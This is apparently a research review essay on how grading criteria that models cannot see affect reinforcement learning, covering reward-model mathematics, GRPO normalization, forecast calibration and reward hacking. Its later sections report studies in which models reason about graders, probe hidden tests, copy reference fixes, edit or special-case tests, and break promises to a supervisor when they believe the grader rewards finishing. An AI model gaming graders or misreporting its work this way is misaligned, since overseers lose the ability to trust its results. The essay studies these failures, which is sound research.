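Sharma and colleagues come closest, finding that implicit requirements and the synthesis of information from several sources together accounted for 45–50% of failures. This is a share of all failures, not a failure rate, so it depends partly on how many criteria of each type a rubric has. Suppose a system misses four of a rubric's 12 implicit criteria and two of its four explicit criteria. Implicit criteria then account for two-thirds of the failures, even though the system met a larger share of the implicit criteria (67%) than of the explicit ones (50%). Implicit criteria are among the most common types in *ResearchRubrics*, which could raise their share of failures.

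LifeSearch and the dataset from Mehta and colleagues also label each criterion as explicit or implicit. The main LifeSearch results give scores by subject (GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 63.4% overall), and Mehta and colleagues report the share of tasks passed and the average share of criteria met. Both teams have released their benchmarks, so other researchers could run models on them and calculate the missing comparison between explicit and implicit criteria fairly cheaply.

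Even a large gap wouldn't show whether the models or the criteria were at fault. Here too, it would help to have competent people answer the requests without seeing the rubric, as in Cognition's check with outside engineers.

### Rules that only the grader reads

Some developers withhold written rules from the model on purpose. In the reinforcement learning stage of constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI judge uses a written principle to compare pairs of answers. Its choices train a reward model, which is used to train the main model. The main model doesn't need the principles in its prompt, because the aim is for it to behave well without them.

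OpenAI's deliberative alignment also teaches a model written policies, starting with examples. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains, a reasoning model first answers requests with the relevant safety policies in its context, writing out its reasoning. Developers then train a model to produce the same reasoning and answers from the requests alone. Reinforcement learning often follows, and in OpenAI's version the judge is given the policies but the model being trained is not. By then the model has already been trained on many examples of how to apply the policies, so it doesn't have to infer them from its scores.

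OpenAI's full specification for its models is long, and *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) notes that including it with every request would be costly. A model that has learned the rules can apply them without having them in its prompt.

Both methods suit standing rules. For example, the model can learn to include a warning about nuts if a judge rewards the warning every time. But when grades depend on a note about each party's guests, the model has no way to learn from them who is coming tonight.

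Sparrow shows that a model can learn standing rules from raters' judgments, though imperfectly. When people tried to make the trained model break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

Some rules hold for one customer but not for another. A hotel might want its assistant never to recommend restaurants outside the building, while a tourist office wants the opposite. If the same model serves both, and nothing in the request shows which one it is working for, it can't learn the hotel's rule from grades any more than it can learn a guest's allergy. *Reasoning over Boundaries* makes a similar point about rules that vary between applications or change over time, and recommends giving them to the model when it answers.

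## What does a model learn from such grades?

A model that can't see which fact or rule applies can't tailor its answer to it, so the same answer gets different grades in different cases. Training methods combine these grades in different ways, and for the dessert request they don't all lead to the same dessert.

### Numerical grades

Write the grade as r(x, y, c), where x is the request the model can see, y is its answer and c is the hidden context. Almond cake gets r = 1 when nobody has the allergy and r = 0 when somebody does. If the model gives answer y with probability π(y | x), its expected grade on the request is

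Σ_y Σ_c π(y | x) P(c | x) r(x, y, c) = Σ_y π(y | x) r̄(x, y)

where r̄(x, y) = Σ_c P(c | x) r(x, y, c) is the answer's average grade across all the situations that could lie behind the request. The two sides are equal because the model chooses y without knowing c, so we can sum over c first. The expected grade is therefore highest if the model always gives the answer with the highest average.

Reinforcement learning moves towards that answer in small steps. Each step makes the graded answer more or less likely, in proportion to how far its grade was above or below a baseline. A failed cake makes cake less likely, which is a step in the wrong direction, but the average step is the same as if every cake had received 0.8.

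Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on numerical grades also learns each answer's average grade if it minimizes squared error. For a predicted score u and a grade r, the expected squared error is u² − 2u·E[r] + E[r²], which is lowest at u = E[r].

So cake still scores higher than fruit salad, 0.8 to 0.7, even though it fails at one dinner in five. The rater who fails tonight's cake may be unfair to the model, but her grade does no harm in training if other raters pass cake at the other four dinners.

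This takes a fair number of grades. If raters grade only ten cakes, there is about a 12% chance that four or more go to parties with an allergic guest, which would put cake's average below 0.7. With a hundred cakes, the chance of falling below 0.7 is under 1%.

The graded cases also have to resemble real ones. Cake scores higher on average than fruit salad only while fewer than 30% of the graded dinners involve an allergy. Suppose the people who collect the cases prefer difficult ones, and 40% of the graded dinners involve an allergy. Cake then averages 0.6, and the model learns to suggest fruit salad. With real users, the model averages 0.7 per dinner when it could have averaged 0.8 by suggesting cake, and four in five hosts give up cake even though none of their guests has an allergy. More data collected the same way won't help, because it would have the same excess of allergies.

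Averaging also can't remove a bias that always shifts grades in the same direction. If outcome bias leads raters to give a failed cake −0.5 instead of 0, the average grade for cake falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the same as for fruit salad.

### Choices between two answers

Many reward models learn from choices between answers, and a choice doesn't record how much better the winner was. This matters when the hidden context makes an answer disastrous. Suppose cake is worth −5 when a guest has the allergy, because she ends up in hospital. Its average value is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, far below fruit salad's 0.7. But a rater who knows the guests at each dinner will prefer cake 80% of the time. Under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, the reward model fits these choices by scoring cake about 1.39 points higher, and reinforcement learning then favours cake.

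The choices would be the same if the allergic reaction were worth −500. Based on the true averages, a model should stop suggesting cake once more than 5% of parties have an allergic guest, but a model trained on choices between these two desserts doesn't stop until 50%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that a reward model ranks answers by Borda count if it can give each answer any score and is fitted with the usual formula to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other answers.

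The proof considers the model when it fits the data as well as it can. The model's scores predict how often each answer should win. If an answer won more often than predicted, raising its score would improve the fit, so at the best fit its predicted and actual wins must match. All the answers face the same competition, so an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins. The answer with more actual wins must therefore have the higher score. The theorem also allows for a small penalty on extreme scores, which doesn't affect the order.

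The top score can therefore depend on whether an answer nobody should choose is included. Suppose 40% of the graded parties have an allergic guest, and the options are cake, fruit salad and plain grapes, which every host likes less than fruit salad. Hosts without an allergic guest prefer cake, then fruit salad, then grapes. The others prefer fruit salad, then grapes, then cake. Cake beats each alternative 60% of the time. Fruit salad beats cake 40% of the time and always beats grapes, so its average win rate is 70% and it gets the top score. Without the grapes, cake would have come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

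Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile rank across contexts. In a household with an allergy, cake ranks last whether it is slightly worse than grapes or deadly. Rare but extreme effects therefore count for less than they would in an average of values. This can be useful, because giving full weight to extreme preferences could let a small group of raters dominate. But a Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do.

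Comparisons and averages often rank answers in the same order, for example when hidden context independently adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value. An allergy doesn't do this, because it changes the value of cake but not of fruit salad. In general, no method can recover the averages from comparisons alone. Whether cake is worth 0 or −5 to an allergic guest, the choices between cake and fruit salad are the same, but the best answer differs between the two cases.

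The theorem covers only the reward model. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the starting model and the Borda count both affect how far later training shifts the main model towards an answer. A model that almost never suggests grapes won't suddenly start because the reward model scores them highly.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context even if nobody recorded it. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, answer a has a mean score μ_a and a standard deviation σ_a, and it beats answer b with probability Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

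The comparisons can reveal the spread. With an allergy at one party in five, cake beats fruit salad 80% of the time and grapes 80% of the time, even though fruit salad always beats grapes. A single score for each dessert can't fit this, because if fruit salad is far above grapes and cake is above fruit salad, cake should beat grapes nearly every time. A wide spread for cake fits much better, because cake is then usually the best dessert and sometimes the worst.

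The researchers first tried the method on artificial data. Each answer was a number between 0 and 1. An answer below 0.8 was worth its own value, and one above 0.8 was worth double its value or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. An ordinary reward model's scores followed the Borda count rather than the average, as the theorem predicts. The new method gave a wide spread for answers above 0.8, where the coin toss mattered.

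They then used Anthropic's comparisons from 2022. In half of these, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include the raters' instruction, so the instruction was hidden context. The method estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from that input. In the first version, that share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined.

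The combined data also left the ordinary reward model open to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. It scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of them. The second version of the new method did so for 32% when the researchers used its average scores, but for only 13% when they judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its score range, because raters following the harmlessness instruction had marked the harmful answers down. It picked the more helpful answer to ordinary requests 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model.

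These tests measured only the reward models' scores, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with them. The hidden context was also unusually simple, with two instructions that each covered half the data. For the dessert request, judging cake by the bottom 1% of its range would rule it out whenever more than about one party in a hundred has an allergic guest. That makes sense if the guest ends up in hospital, but it is needless caution again if she only goes without dessert.

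### Grading several attempts together

The argument that numerical grades average out assumes that training uses the grades as they are. A widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rescales them first. The model answers the same request several times, and each answer gets an "advantage", which determines how strongly training pushes towards or away from it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grading errors, gives the formula:

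A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's grades, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Subtracting the mean does no harm, but dividing by the standard deviation changes what the grades add up to when hidden context varies. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, four suggesting cake and four suggesting fruit salad, and the grader judges all eight against the same party:

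| Party | Grades (cake, fruit salad) | Cake's advantage without dividing | Cake's advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allergy | 1, 0.7 | +0.15 | +1 |
| Allergy, cake worth 0 | 0, 0.7 | −0.35 | −1 |
| Allergy, cake worth −5 | −5, 0.7 | −2.85 | −1 |

With an allergy at one party in five, the undivided advantages for cake average +0.05 if the failure is mild and −0.45 if it is disastrous, so the model learns the right dessert in both cases. The divided advantages average +0.6 in both cases. Dividing gives every party equal weight, however bad the failure, so the model learns to prefer cake as long as fewer than half the parties have an allergy. A developer who collects numerical grades to record how bad a failure was can therefore lose that information by dividing. This follows from the formula when the attempts contain only two different answers, but it remains a prediction because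 none of the training experiments described here varied how bad a hidden failure was.

The experiments test whether a model can learn when grades for a whole group sometimes reverse, as they do at a party with an allergic guest. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, flipped every test result for all the attempts at it. On average this multiplies the advantages by 1 − 2p, the same arithmetic that gives cake +0.6 when p is 20%.

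The model's average score on separate, correctly graded problems was 0.890 when no training grades were flipped. It stayed within one percentage point of that with grades flipped in up to 20% of groups, was 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40% and above. Results varied between runs, so the true effect at 20% could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping the results of individual attempts seemed to do more damage than flipping those of whole groups. The final score was 0.863 when the researchers flipped 10% of attempts and 0.883 when they flipped 10% of groups, though the first figure comes from only two runs. If the difference is real, a fact about the user that affects every attempt alike does less harm than a grader who is inconsistent from one attempt to the next.

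In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out when errors in pass-or-fail grades only slow learning and when they reverse it. The outcome depends on J, the share of good answers the grader passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. If J is positive, the model learns more slowly but in theory ends up as accurate as it would with error-free grades. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, learning reversed at the predicted point.

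By this measure, a test that fails 60% of working programs over an unstated detail, but never passes a broken one, has J = 0.4. Training on it should work, but slowly. However, the theory assumes that good answers are marked wrong at random, whereas a test that requires one particular function name fails working programs for the same reason every time the task comes up.

That difference seems to matter a lot. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model on problems whose answer keys were wrong and stayed wrong for all three passes through the data. Accuracy was 8–10% lower than after training on correct keys. When only a tenth of the keys were wrong, it was 1.5% lower. Five modified training methods, including one that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, did not make up for the wrong keys.

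The wrong answer keys were mistakes that the same model had made earlier, so training rewarded errors it was already prone to. This makes the test harsher than most cases of hidden context. Zhu and Kang's second experiment is closer to ordinary grading. Models had to turn 600 questions into database queries, and each question had a reference query written by a person. The researchers checked all 600 references and corrected 372 (62%). Five models trained on the original references were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

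Some of those faults arose because a plain-English question can have more than one reading, while the reference query reflects only one. A grader who assumes an unstated requirement relies on one reading in much the same way. Other faults were mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two kinds.

In the notation above, Plesner and colleagues drew a new c each time the model saw x, while Zhu and Kang kept one c for each x. The grades for a single request can average out only in the first case. In the second case, a model can still benefit when grades average out across similar requests, such as those about thousands of different dinner parties. But if it sees the same request many times, it can also memorize which dessert passed.

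### Requirements that a model can only guess

The tests for pylint-4551 required a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue. If a model has a 1 in 64 chance of passing such a task on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts passes is 1 − (63/64)^8, or about 12%.

The other 88% of the time, all eight attempts get failing grades, so every grade equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The developer has paid to run eight attempts, but the model doesn't change, even if all eight fixed the bug.

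When only one of the eight attempts passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. In general, each pass gets √(fails / passes), which is +1 in an evenly split group. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that this weight grows without limit as passes become rarer. The extra weight is useful if the lone pass contains a rare insight, but here it rewards a lucky guess at a name. A working fix that uses a different name gets the same −0.38 as code that doesn't run.

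The +2.65 applies to the whole attempt, including its comments, its style and any detours on the way to the fix. Over many tasks, the effects on features unrelated to passing should cancel out. The effect on the function name doesn't cancel, but learning that name helps only if the same task comes up again. A model might also learn something more general, such as that programmers like function names beginning with "get", which would improve its odds on other tasks. It may also be able to improve those odds without guessing, by finding out what the tests check.

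Partial marks, like those Mehta and colleagues used in training, avoid this problem. If no attempt can meet one of the criteria, every attempt loses the same amount. Subtracting the mean removes that loss, so the model learns only from the other criteria.

The most direct evidence on lucky passes comes from ordinary questions that a model can get right by guessing. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that with four options and 16 attempts, pure guessing would produce four correct answers on average. If only one attempt is right, the model has done worse than chance, yet that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87. In a set of about 7,400 mathematics problems without options, 56% still had answers that a model might guess, such as small whole numbers.

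Their remedy gives every correct attempt the same weight, however rare it is. A very small model (0.5 billion parameters) trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% under the standard formula. Most of the gain came from benchmarks with few possible answers, and on one set of open-ended problems the model did worse (53.6% against 56.6%). Another variant, which only leaves out the division by the standard deviation, averaged 34.2%, no better than the standard formula. The large weight on lucky guesses may therefore do some harm, but the evidence is weak.

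There is more evidence about tasks where every attempt fails. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) followed 147 problems that a small model had failed 64 times in a row. After 1,200 training steps, the model still failed all eight attempts at more than 75% of them. Although these problems were hard but fair, the formula treats very hard problems and impossible demands the same way.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 35% of coding attempts early in training were in groups where all eight failed. When the researchers stopped training on tasks the model repeatedly failed, it became no more accurate. This suggests that such tasks mostly waste computing time, as the formula implies, rather than teach bad habits.

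Liu and colleagues also audited 17,861 coding tasks that had passed the standard check, meaning their tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. An AI agent wrote a correct fix that differed from the original and ran the tests on it. If this fix failed, the tests were too strict. The agent also wrote plausible but wrong fixes to see whether they would pass. It judged the tests too strict in 17.6% of the tasks and too loose in 30%. In a further 6.9%, the tests were sound but the issue left out something they reasonably required, so the agent added it.

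The researchers then trained one model on the 7,500 tasks that survived the audit and another on 7,500 tasks that mostly had not. The first model did better on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where they compared the two. By step 250, it had solved 35% of its training tasks on all eight attempts, versus 24% for the second. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports a similar benefit from removing coding problems that seemed to have faulty tests.

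Cleaning up the tasks helps, but these experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from removing hidden demands. The tasks Liu and colleagues rejected had loose tests more often than strict ones, and loose tests cause a different problem because they reward fixes that don't work. Isolating the effect of hidden demands would take two versions of the same tasks, one that states every requirement in the issue and one that leaves some out. The 1-in-64 example is a calculation about the training formula, and the size of the effect on a real model is unknown until someone runs that comparison.

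### Why forecasts are different

The forecaster in *Future-as-Label* could learn from outcomes it could not have known, because it answered with probabilities and was rewarded with a proper scoring rule. The arithmetic of the Brier score shows why this works.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a forecast's loss is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecast of 100% has a loss of 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, so its expected loss is 0.30. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the hidden outcome, and no forecast can reduce it. The second term is zero only if q = p.

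This works only if training preserves the size of each loss. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who claims 100% does better than the honest one seven times out of ten, but has a much larger loss the other three times. If training counted only who did better each time, it would favour the false certainty. Dividing by the group's standard deviation has this effect. In a group where half the forecasts are 70% and half are 100%, the overconfident ones get +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of +0.4.

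Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this overconfidence in practice. They first used 20 artificial types of question, each with its own true probability. They rewarded forecasts with another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the standard formula, the forecasts were 99% for anything more likely than not and 1% for everything else. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points when the formula left out the division.

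The same thing happened when they trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The gap was 29 points with the division and about 4 without it. Accuracy was almost the same either way (67% and 68%) when each forecast was turned into a yes or no, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. This is the best experimental support for the idea that the division distorts how a model learns from hidden context. But it comes from forecasts, and none of these studies has shown the same distortion in advice, such as which dessert to choose.

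Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left out the division for this reason in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Using the same set-up as *Future-as-Label*, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 7,076 questions and tested it on another 965. With the Brier score as the reward, the model's Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165. The average gap between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 11 points to just under 6.

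They also tried four other proper scoring rules. In theory all five reward honesty equally, but one that concentrates on forecasts near 50% left the gap at 9.5 points, while the logarithmic rule cut it to 4.3. Most of these figures come from a single training run per rule, so small differences between the rules may not mean much. Still, a rule that makes honesty the best policy doesn't guarantee that a model will become equally honest in limited training.

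Developers also have to decide what loss to assign when a model gives no usable forecast. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes two options: a loss of 1, the worst possible, or a loss of 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

Most training on right-or-wrong questions doesn't require the model to give a probability. The model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this isn't a proper scoring rule and should be expected to produce overconfidence. The reward favours the most likely answer but doesn't encourage the model to report how likely that answer is.

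*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. The model gives an answer and a confidence level, and the reward combines a mark for correctness with a Brier score for the confidence. If raters approve almond cake for four dinners in five, a model trained this way should, in theory, keep suggesting it and learn to say that it is 80% sure.

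## Do hidden criteria encourage reward hacking?

A model that knows only that one dinner party in five has an allergic guest gets its highest average score, 0.8, by always suggesting almond cake. If it could find out which parties those were, it would suggest fruit salad for them and cake for the rest, and average 0.94. Training rewards this 0.14 gain whether the model gets the information by asking the host or by looking for the rater's notes.

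This is a reason to suspect that hidden criteria encourage reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that does not serve the purpose of the task. The full argument goes like this:

1. The grade depends on something the task doesn't mention.
2. A model that works out what the grader wants therefore scores higher than one that only does the task well.
3. Training reinforces whatever led to high scores, including the habit of thinking about the grader.
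4. The habit carries over to tasks where pleasing the grader and doing the task are different things, and there the model cheats.

The coding benchmarks show that the first premise is sometimes true. The second is true only if something the model can see or remember bears on the hidden criterion. Otherwise, thinking about the rater gains the model nothing, and the grades average out. The incentive to think about the rater is greatest when the task omits information that the model can get elsewhere, as GPT-5.2 did when it remembered an unstated parameter.

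Getting the missing information isn't always hacking, either. A model that reads a note about the guest's allergy gives better advice, whereas only the tests depend on the function name get_annotation. The argument that hidden criteria encourage hacking is strongest for arbitrary demands like this name, because working to meet them doesn't help the user.

If training makes a model focus more on its grader, hidden criteria aren't needed to explain it. Every grader rewards a model for working out what scores well, even if the task states all the criteria. Hidden criteria could strengthen this incentive.

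### Do models think about their graders?

Hidden criteria do encourage reward hacking, in some cases more as training goes on. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or monitoring that isn't part of the task's scenario. An AI monitor that read o3's written reasoning found more metagaming as training went on, both in tests of the model's honesty and in hard engineering tasks. In one test, metagaming increased even though the reasoning did not get longer. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. In an impossible coding task, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

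However, the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed stayed very low over the same period of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming isn't harmful in itself, which seems right, since a student doesn't cheat by wondering what the examiner wants.

There is some evidence that thinking about the grader increases a model's reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost reward had depended on requirements missing from the tasks.

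*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what agents do after reasoning about how they will be graded. In its experiments, coding agents bargain with each other for time on a shared computer. One agent running GLM-5.3 had no time left before its deadline and reasoned that "the graders likely check whether I correctly handle the constraint". It then honestly declined to request time it couldn't use. In an earlier version of the experiments built on SWE-bench, GLM-5.3 reasoned that "the task is to make the hidden tests pass", looked up the project's own fix and submitted it. The researchers chose these excerpts as illustrations and don't report how often such behavior occurs.

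Copying the original fix gives the model any function name that the issue left out. But copying would also pass a fair test, so the model would have had a reason to copy either way.

Other agents have tried to learn about the tests themselves. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR also reported in August 2026 that agents in a security evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored. None of these cases shows that unfair tests prompted the agents to look for this information.

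### Serving the task or serving the grader

A model that does what graders reward behaves the same as one that does what users want, as long as graders reward what users want. Højmark and colleagues tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about the grader.

They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers one style of Python and users prefer another. The styles are equally good. For example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with an ordinary loop. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code. The measure of "reward-seeking" is

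R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the model sides with users. (For most comparisons the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

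The documents have to contrast the two parties' preferences, because when earlier trials gave only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so a model can't just imitate behavior it has read about.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurements correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, they showed the model trained to please users slightly favoring the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that model.

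Among four versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, the later ones sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the model's preference between them changed much less, so the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

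A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish the job. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
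|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The main change was that it became honest once it believed the grader wanted honesty. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the job done.

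These results support the claim that training can strengthen a habit of serving the grader. Højmark and colleagues also have some evidence about whether such habits spread. Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. On the comprehension measure, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 without this training, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them. But this shows reward hacking leading to reward-seeking, and the argument about hidden criteria also requires reward-seeking to lead to reward hacking.

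A model can have bad habits without seeking reward. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes that training instills and that persist even where they are no longer rewarded. Training on hidden function names might produce only reflexes, such as a habit of starting names with "get". That would be irritating, but much less dangerous than a general tendency to try to please graders.

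The o3 results come mostly from short tasks. More importantly for hidden criteria, all four versions come from one training run. Nobody trained a second o3 on tasks that stated every requirement, so we can't tell whether that model would have sided with the grader less.

### The case for hiding tests

Hiding criteria can also prevent cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the task. For example, if the task implied that a function should return 2, a test might require 3. They told the models to follow the task, so a model could pass only by cheating.

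When models could see and edit the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer, or that counted calls to a function and changed its output accordingly. Cheating was much rarer on a set of shorter, single-file problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one wrong value.

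Hiding the tests reduced cheating on the SWE-bench problems to almost zero. This was nearly inevitable, because a model can hardly produce the wrong answer a test requires without knowing what that answer is. The result shows that hiding tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but not that it makes models less willing to. The models had also already been trained, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from hidden tests during training.

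The models also did worse on the original problems when they couldn't see the tests. Some of that drop probably comes from the missing context, because a model that can read the tests can look up any name the issue leaves out. But visible tests also help a model find real bugs in its work, so unfair grading doesn't explain the whole drop. Letting models read the tests but not change them was a compromise that restored honest performance and stopped the editing, though not the other tricks.

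Clear instructions also helped. On one set of contradictory problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. The strict prompt worked less well on o3, which still cheated 33% of the time. On the SWE-bench problems, letting GPT-5 flag an error and quit cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. The same option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

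This is the best evidence that some kind of vagueness encourages reward hacking, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also names ambiguous tasks as one of its sources. But in both cases the vagueness is about what the model may do, such as whether it can touch certain files or what takes priority in a conflict. When a function name is hidden, the missing information is about what the model has to produce, and instructions could omit it while being perfectly clear about cheating.

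A developer can also hide a test without hiding a requirement. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. Its hidden tests check the same features in combination, so a program that meets the specification should pass them. The leading agents all mastered the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

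*SpecBench* uses the gap between visible and hidden test results as a measure of reward hacking, which is probably too harsh on the agents. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. Large programs have more features that can interfere with each other, and even an honest programmer makes mistakes in them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of reward hacking, and that hidden tests added very little. Hidden tests seem more useful for checking whether a program works than for detecting whether the model cheated.

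### When the criteria keep changing

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that making a rubric less predictable reduced reward hacking, the opposite of what we would expect if unpredictable grading encouraged it.

Researchers trained small models on medical and scientific questions, with a cheap AI judge scoring each answer against a rubric. A stronger judge from another company regularly graded the models on separate questions. For the largest model, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31% about 240 steps into training and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

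The rubric was not in the prompt, but the models learned to exploit it through the scores alone. Many of its criteria, such as "well-organized", were the same for question after question. A model can satisfy that criterion every time by opening its answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains.

To counter this, the researchers ignored a random selection of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all attempts at a question. When they dropped about half, the largest model's score from the stronger judge late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4% on scientific questions and 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medical ones. Scores on the full training rubrics hardly changed. Quality still declined late in training, but less, falling 16 points from its peak on scientific questions instead of 21.5.

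A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests a possible reason. If a grader is complex and hard to guess, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

However, dropping criteria doesn't add unstated demands, and every criterion that remains can be fair. The model also can't find out which criteria count this time, so it gains nothing by trying. A function name in a public code repository is different, because the model might find it by looking. If this reasoning is right, hidden criteria encourage reward hacking mainly when a model can discover them by improper means.

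Reward hacking can also result from a rubric with too few criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with a stronger judge substantially reduced how much the model exploited the judge's mistakes. But when the rubric left out important ways for an answer to fail, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model before training. Showing the model the full rubric wouldn't have helped, because the missing criteria weren't in it.

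### The dispute over models that learned to mislead

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) seems at first to connect missing information with reward hacking. In its experiments, models trained on human-style feedback became better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but the answers got no better. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice.

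In 2026, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* challenged that experiment. The critics had been trying to build on the original paper's code when they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They found that the reward model scored each argument using only the question and the two answers, without the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right. The model in training received only the first few hundred words of each story. GPT-4o, which the critics used to check the shortened stories, judged that about 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough of the story to settle the question.

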